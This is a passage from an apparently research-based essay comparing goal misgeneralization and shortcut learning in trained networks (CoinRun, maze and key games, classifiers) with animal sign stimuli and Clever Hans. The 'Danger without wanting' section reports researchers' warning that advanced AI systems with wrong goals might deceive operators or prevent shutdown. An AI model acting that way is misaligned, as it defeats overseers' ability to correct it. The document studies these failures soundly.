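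Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed slightly less often than that, so the coin seems to have had some influence.

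Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. That program reached the coin in 55.50% of levels because many coins lie on the way. The researchers think the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

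Armstrong and colleagues also present an agent that does turn back for the coin and reached it in 71.70% of levels. The agent explored some of the new levels without reward, and a person then told it which of two possible reward functions was correct. The method is proprietary and its developers are promoting it, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

### The wall that gave way

In an ordinary level, "keep going right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart.

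The test also compared two parts of the agent. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated. The two parts share their convolutional layers but have separate final layers.

The researchers first compared the critic's estimates for 950 screens from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The end of the level therefore works much like a sign stimulus for the critic, since it produces a high estimate even without the coin.

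When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through it. The agent passed through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent heading for whatever its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or returned to it.

The critic helps to train the actor but doesn't choose actions during play. No training level had any space beyond the wall, so training never tested whether the two parts agreed about it. The actor's behaviour fits a preferred direction better than a preferred place, but its mismatch with the critic still makes it hard to say that the agent's whole network serves a single goal.

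### Corners, dishes and keys

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze game in which a mouse has to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region in that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

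In another game, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. This is one of the clearest resemblances to a sign stimulus in these games, because the look of a key attracted the agent even when there was no key to collect.

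In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many exceptions are needed in training to prevent such failures. They built three similar games and varied the share of training levels where the intended goal and its substitute required different behaviour.

| Game | What the agent might pursue instead | Exceptions needed with ordinary training |
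|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Keys | About 10% |

Rare exceptions have little effect, probably because they barely change an agent's average reward. If an agent earns the maximum reward of 1 in ordinary levels and nothing in exceptions, and exceptions make up 1% of levels, its average reward is 0.99. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the maximum can therefore leave its behaviour unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that the failure can occur under those conditions but not that it must.

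They also tried training methods that favour levels with high regret. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. In the example, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in the exceptions, so these methods would keep returning to the exceptions. In the corner game, every version they tested prevented the failure when exceptions made up 1% of levels. The methods worked less well when exceptions were rarer or regret was hard to estimate. In the keys game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it could not reliably estimate the best possible reward.

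### Colour, shape and consistent choices

In the games so far, the agent's apparent goal was mostly a position or direction. Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). It seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape, whereas classifiers often appear to favour texture over shape.

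Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the original game shrank each screen before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

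The proposed explanation depends on how the network receives colour. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line through either the red grid or the green grid, and training rewards both methods equally. An agent that uses the red grid can also detect a yellow gem or a red line, but not a green line. An agent that uses the green grid can detect the green line but not the red one.

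To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The choice of grid therefore seems to explain much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all of it. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently.

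In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) report the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing agents' choices after training more than colour. The agents had learned to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some in one stage of training and some in two stages with different objects. The study used different mazes, objects and picture sizes from the earlier ones, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that neither preference is a fixed property of such agents.

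Brown and Young then asked whether an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects were consistent. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and fitted a score *s* to each object so that

P(choose *A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training required such consistency.

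Consistent choices alone don't show that an agent has a goal, because adding up responses to separate cues can also produce them. A herring gull whose response to an egg is the sum of its responses to size, colour and speckles will rank dummy eggs consistently. Brown and Young's own model is close to this, since it scores each object by adding values for its features. With the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in the full study, it predicted their choices fairly well.

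The model also helps explain why goals from early training persist. Training raises the values of an object's features until their total reaches a fixed level, *T*. If the object has two features that are learned equally fast and its current total is *V*, each feature gains (*T* − *V*)/2. If *T* is 6, for example, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" values of 3 each. Later training on a red diamond starts from a total of 3, the value of "red", so each feature gains only 1.5. "Cross" is still at 3 and "diamond" is at 1.5, so the agent should prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond even though it trained on diamonds last.

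In the real agents, early values also persisted, and a shared feature held back learning about new features. But the order of training probably matters less than the example suggests, because a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well. Each agent was also trained only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between agents.

### Agents and devices

Since consistent choices don't establish that an agent is pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues needed another test for goal-directed behaviour. They adapted one that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a path, τ, through an environment. One is that an "agent" was trying to maximize some reward, *R*. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule, *d*, that turns observations into actions. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over many candidates:

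*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) · *p*(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) · *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*R*) and *p*(*d*) are the probabilities assigned to each reward and each rule before the path is observed. If *p*_agent is higher on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. If the agent also earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization.

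The researchers tried the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. Any accessible square could be a goal, and a device could respond only to the type of square directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
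| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves randomly from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but they are easy ones. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with a program instead of taking them from trained networks, and they made the misdirected path the shortest route to the old goal. They acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities are hard to choose for real tasks and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical. They didn't carry it out for CoinRun.

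The answer also depends on which devices are on the list. A device that sees only one square ahead can't easily produce a direct route across a grid, so the agent explanation of such a route is more probable. If the list for CoinRun included "go right and jump over obstacles", with a reasonable starting probability, the device explanation might be more probable there. The definition therefore tests whether goals predict behaviour better than a particular set of rules, not whether anything inside the system represents a goal.

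### What maze networks encode

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

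Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. If the agent were choosing the quickest route, its choice should depend only on the steps, since it can't walk through walls. This suggests that cheese has a stronger effect when it looks close, which is more like reacting to a cue than pursuing a goal.

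The researchers also found something more like a stored target. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations (the numbers its units produce). In eleven of these channels, the activations followed the cheese's position. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. Replacing them with ones from a different maze where the cheese was in the same position changed it in only 11%.

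Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set one position in one channel to a large value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This resembles a dummy experiment, with an artificial signal inside the network standing in for the cheese. It didn't work for every location, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

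These channels might represent a goal, or they might hold only the location of the cheese, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. Changing the location they encode would redirect the agent in either case. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked at the last convolutional layer of the same network and found many channels that correspond to "go up", "go right" and so on. These channels pointed along the route to the cheese when it was in its usual region, but often pointed to the top right corner when it was elsewhere. Part of the failure may therefore arise where the network turns what it has detected into directions, just as a classifier may detect the bird and still base its answer on the background.

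*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, and finally a gem. In a test maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in up to 94% of trials, and it could still navigate the maze. The agent's choice of target was therefore at least partly separable from its ability to reach it, as one would expect of a system that can pursue different targets. But most of the results come from a single saved version of one network, and the changes pushed its activations outside their normal range.

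The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network (one that carries activations over from one step to the next) that plays this game. Some of the network's channels show which way it will push a box from each position. The network builds paths out of these moves, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. This is much closer to pursuing a goal than anything the CoinRun agent needs to do. It shows that a game-playing network can learn to plan, but it doesn't show that networks that misgeneralize usually do.

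### Danger without wanting

The experiments give good reason to doubt the claim that an AI system can't be dangerous unless it wants something. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a system does, without assuming desires or an internal search for ways to reach a goal. An agent that fails because it has lost its skills may cause accidents, but one that fails with its skills intact can use them to reach a harmful outcome. Even an agent following a rule as simple as "go right" could do this if the harmful outcome lay to the right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to make the related point that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the reward correctly.

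It still matters whether a system reacts to a cue or pursues a goal, because the two call for different precautions. An obstacle may stop a system that only reacts, as the wall stopped Armstrong and colleagues' agent, but a system that plans may find a way around it. Langosco and colleagues also warn that advanced systems with the wrong goal might deceive their operators or prevent them from shutting the systems down. To do so, a system would have to predict how people will act and choose its actions accordingly. The rule "go right" involves neither, and the researchers say they haven't demonstrated a network that has learned its own optimization process. The games support the claim that a system can behave skilfully and cause harm without wanting anything, but they are not evidence that such a system would resist control.

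These experiments also can't show how often larger systems will fail in this way. The agents were small networks that learned one game from scratch, and the researchers chose training levels in which a particular substitute would work. Brown and Young hope to understand AI systems that go through many kinds of training, but they tested only one or two stages of training, with a single network design in simple mazes. Even among these games, the share of exceptions needed to prevent the failure ranged from about 1% to 10%, and changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

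## How evolution and network training differ in shaping detectors

A gull chick and an image classifier can make the same kind of mistake even though very different processes shaped their detectors. Those processes affect which cues a detector uses, which errors it tends to make and what could correct it, so the two may behave differently in untested cases.

### Signals and cues

Biologists who study communication distinguish signals from cues. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response to it also evolved. A cue also provides information, but selection did not shape it to do so (*The evolution of sex peptide*). Releasers are signals in this sense, but other sign stimuli, such as the polarized light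 that leads mayflies to water, are only cues.

According to *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa*, features of the receiver put selective pressure on the signal's design, and the signal in turn selects for receivers that can detect it. Suppose gull chicks once pecked slightly more at any contrasting mark on a bill. Parents with a clearer mark would have fed their chicks more efficiently, and chicks that responded to the mark would have eaten better, so each trait would have made the other more useful. This example illustrates the process and is not a known history of the red patch.

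Nothing similar happens to grass, because a classifier has no effect on how grass looks. The source tag on the horse pictures is slightly different because somebody designed it for viewers to read, but it was meant to identify the picture's source, not to indicate that the picture contained a horse.

The red patch may be so much tidier than a grassy background partly because it is a signal. Ritualization is the evolution of an ordinary movement or structure into a display, and *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* lists exaggeration, simplification and stereotypy among its usual features. Selection for being noticed could therefore make a cue small, standard and conspicuous over generations. But the same paper notes that stereotypy also occurs in instincts unrelated to signalling, so signalling can't be its only cause.

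Artificial systems can evolve signals too, if both sender and receiver can change. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, artificial agents varied in when they returned to a nest and how long they stayed. At first this timing was an accidental cue to where food was, and other agents came to react to it. Selection then turned the timing into a reliable signal. Communication through signal strength required sender and receiver to evolve together, and it never appeared when the agents could use timing instead.

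Fooling images are the closest that image classifiers come to the mutual adaptation of signals and detectors in animals. A program altered these images repeatedly to suit a network, but only the images adapted, because the network's weights stayed fixed. Grass and watermarks are therefore poor counterparts of releasers, but they can still be compared with sign stimuli that are only cues.

### When false alarms are cheap

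Fleeing from a harmless noise costs an animal much less than ignoring a predator, and a short calculation gives the best policy. Let *p* be the probability that a predator made the noise, *C*_false the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of a miss. Count correct choices as costing nothing. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_false, and not responding has an expected cost of *pC*_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle of choosing whichever option has the lower expected cost. The animal should therefore respond when

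(1 − *p*)*C*_false < *pC*_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a classifier also uses this threshold if it ignores how harmful each error is. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, so the animal should flee even when it is 98% likely that nothing is there.

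Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, reaches the same threshold with an example about lions. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack counts as a loss of 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever a noise has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse counts the 100 calories for necessary flights as well, so a miss loses 9,900 more calories than fleeing would have, which is 99 times the loss from a false alarm. He adds that 99% of responses will then be false alarms. That is true for noises right at the threshold, but the animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower.

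In an invented example of how much loss a crude detector can prevent, two animals each hear 1,000 noises, 20 of them made by lions, and their losses follow Nesse's figures.

| Detector | Lions missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0 | 100 | 90.0% | 12,000 |
| Finer | 3 | 10 | 98.7% | 32,700 |

Selection would favour the crude detector, even though the finer one is more accurate. Standard classifier training is closer to selecting for accuracy, since it treats the two kinds of error alike unless developers adjust it. They can give more harmful errors more weight in the loss, change the mix of training examples or move the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that these methods depend heavily on accurate probabilities, which an overconfident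 network does not produce. Selection acts on what happens to the animal, so it can produce a low threshold even if the animal estimates no probabilities.

Some apparent mistakes by animals may therefore be good policy. A gull chick that pecks at a painted stick wastes a little effort, whereas one that ignores its parent misses a meal. But this difference in harm justifies only errors that do little damage. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road loses all of them, so weighing the harms alone would make it cautious. Its behaviour makes sense only because the kind of light that the road reflects once came almost entirely from water, which put *p* close to 1.

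The fact that some errors are worse than others also doesn't justify a classifier's reliance on grass. Lowering its threshold would make it label more images "cow", but a cow on a beach would still score lower than an empty field. No threshold can fix this, because the classifier is using the wrong cue.

### One score for a whole life

Evolution and training both shape detectors according to their results, but the amount of information each result provides is very different. The number of offspring an animal leaves depends on its eyesight, digestion, resistance to disease and luck, so a third offspring can't be traced to the detector that helped. A slightly better detector spreads only if its advantage shows up across many lives.

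Gradient training, by contrast, adjusts each weight individually after every batch of examples, even weights that had only a tiny effect on the answer. Training can therefore use cues that improve accuracy only slightly, while chance events might prevent selection from preserving an equally small advantage. This may be one reason why networks combine so many weak features, while experimenters can describe a gull's choice of egg with only a few. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

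Developers can also correct a network quickly by adding exceptions to its training data. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in just 2% of levels. Mayflies encounter such exceptions only when people build roads, and a female that mistakes a road for water loses her eggs.

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a broader objection to using evolution as a guide to AI training. He was arguing against predictions that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did, or will depart from what they were trained for, as modern humans seem to have departed from maximizing their offspring. Only his argument about the second prediction applies to shortcuts.

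1. Evolution changes a species' genes slightly in each generation, while each animal goes on learning all its life. If a human brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
2. Genes don't carry what an animal has learned, so its offspring must start learning again.
3. Human behaviour therefore comes largely from learning within a lifetime, and evolution's main contribution was to set up the learning process.
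4. A person alive today is not a system that trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. That person is a new system, trained on modern experience.

A classifier that fails on images of beaches is using the same weights that training fitted to images of pastures. This differs from the contrast between ancestral and modern humans, which Pope concludes is no evidence about how a trained network will behave in new conditions.

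That seems right for behaviour that people mostly learn, but it applies much less to inherited responses. An adult mayfly inherits a way of finding water that selection fitted to earlier surroundings, and it dies too soon to learn that roads are not water. This is fairly close to training a network in one environment and using it in another. Gull chicks are somewhere in between, since they hatch with preferences but soon adjust them with experience.

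Pope also says that evolution is uninformative about AI only if the mechanism behind an evolutionary outcome is absent from AI training. Here, the mechanism is a score that barely distinguishes a cue from the object it accompanies, and both evolution and network training have one. This is a reason to think both can produce detectors that rely on the cue, but not to expect networks to fail as often as animals do or to recover in the same way.

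### The rats and the horse

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better comparison for AI training than evolution, and Geirhos and colleagues use examples of such learning to illustrate shortcuts. In one, rats surprised experimenters by appearing to distinguish colours in a maze, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning.

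The story is an anecdote rather than a published experiment. Nicholas Rawlins told it to Felix Wichmann, a co-author of the paper, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. It doesn't include the number of rats or their scores, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

The evidence about Clever Hans is far better. Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, answering by tapping a hoof. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), compared Hans's answers when the questioner knew the solution with those when nobody present did. He also fitted Hans with large blinders, so that the horse could hear the questioner but see him only if the questioner stepped forward.

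| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number, questioner knows it or doesn't | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers, questioner knows the sum or doesn't | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Wearing blinders, questioner in view or out of view | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Pfungst then found the cue by watching the questioners. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't realize they were making these movements. By making them on purpose, Pfungst could get any answer he wanted without asking a question, and by suppressing them he could make Hans fail. These tests showed that Hans was responding to the cue rather than the problem, and the result is cleaner than most of those for classifiers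 and backgrounds.

A test that doesn't reliably block a cue can mislead, as an earlier set of blinders used on the horse Hans shows. The blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. His owner, von Osten, counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that the horse was right more than half the time without any visual cue.

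Machine learning researchers later adopted the term "Clever Hans", and Lapuschkin and colleagues use it for the classifier that relied on the source tag. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the term as equivalent to "shortcut". The paper describes the horse's cue as facial expressions rather than head movements.

Like a classifier with a shortcut, and unlike the herring gull chick, Hans learned his response and was meant to learn a different solution. Von Osten intended him to do arithmetic, so we can say that Hans used the wrong feature without appealing to biological function. His case also counts against Tinbergen's expectation that learned responses depend on the whole situation unless an experimenter works to narrow them. Nobody had tried to narrow Hans's response, yet it depended on a movement so slight that other people watching Pfungst with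 the horse never noticed it.

When blinders hid the questioner, the horse Clever Hans strained to see him and tore at his lines if anyone tied him. A classifier that receives one fixed picture cannot search for a missing cue in this way.

Geirhos and colleagues draw on such cases to recommend restraint in interpreting networks that do well on a test. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan recommended the same restraint with animals in 1903, advising against explaining their behaviour by a higher mental process when a simpler one would do. Geirhos and colleagues also mention blocking, in which an animal that has already linked one cue to an outcome sometimes fails to learn about a second cue that predicts it equally well. A shortcut can similarly hold back a network's learning of the intended feature during training, which makes blocking a closer behavioural parallel than anything in the work on sign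 stimuli.

### Easy cues against reliable ones

A rat in a painted maze can smell the paint much more easily than it can see the colour, and a horse can presumably follow a head movement more easily than it can do a sum. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how similar differences affect networks in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

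Their artificial data had two hidden features, each a number whose sign usually matched the label. The core feature's sign matched 90% of the time, and the shortcut's matched less often. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that combined the two features, and each feature had a multiplier that set how strongly it showed up. Raising a multiplier makes a feature larger but not more informative, so it would not affect an ideal classifier.

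When a shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would have. Some use of the shortcut was reasonable because the two features were correlated, so the comparison with the best classifier is needed to show that the networks overused it. This bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in networks without nonlinear units.

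Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified two-layer network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind. The difference between its reliance on features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²

where *a* is a feature's multiplier and *μ* rises with its predictivity. The network therefore relies more on whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. By this formula the weaker predictor wins once its multiplier is about 1.24 times the other's. The figure is only a guide, since the derivation assumes a very wide network and very little variation within each class. In the corresponding linear network, the bias disappears entirely.

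Size had a similar effect in pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even when it was the less predictive of the two. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value warranted. The networks classified more birds correctly on mismatched backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour. A background may therefore become a shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture.

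That explanation must be incomplete, because Kirichenko and colleagues' networks relied on the bird when the task was to name the background. Availability is also hard to measure separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, and that the measure can miss a shortcut the network learns later than another.

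Even so, the distinction makes the claim that "the easier detector tends to win" more precise, and it applies to animals in a slightly different form. A cue's availability to an animal depends on senses that also evolved. Rats, for example, had a keen sense of smell long before experimenters put them in painted mazes. When the cue is a releaser, selection on the sender can make it more available over generations. In a dataset, a cue's availability depends on the pictures people happened to collect and the network they chose to train.
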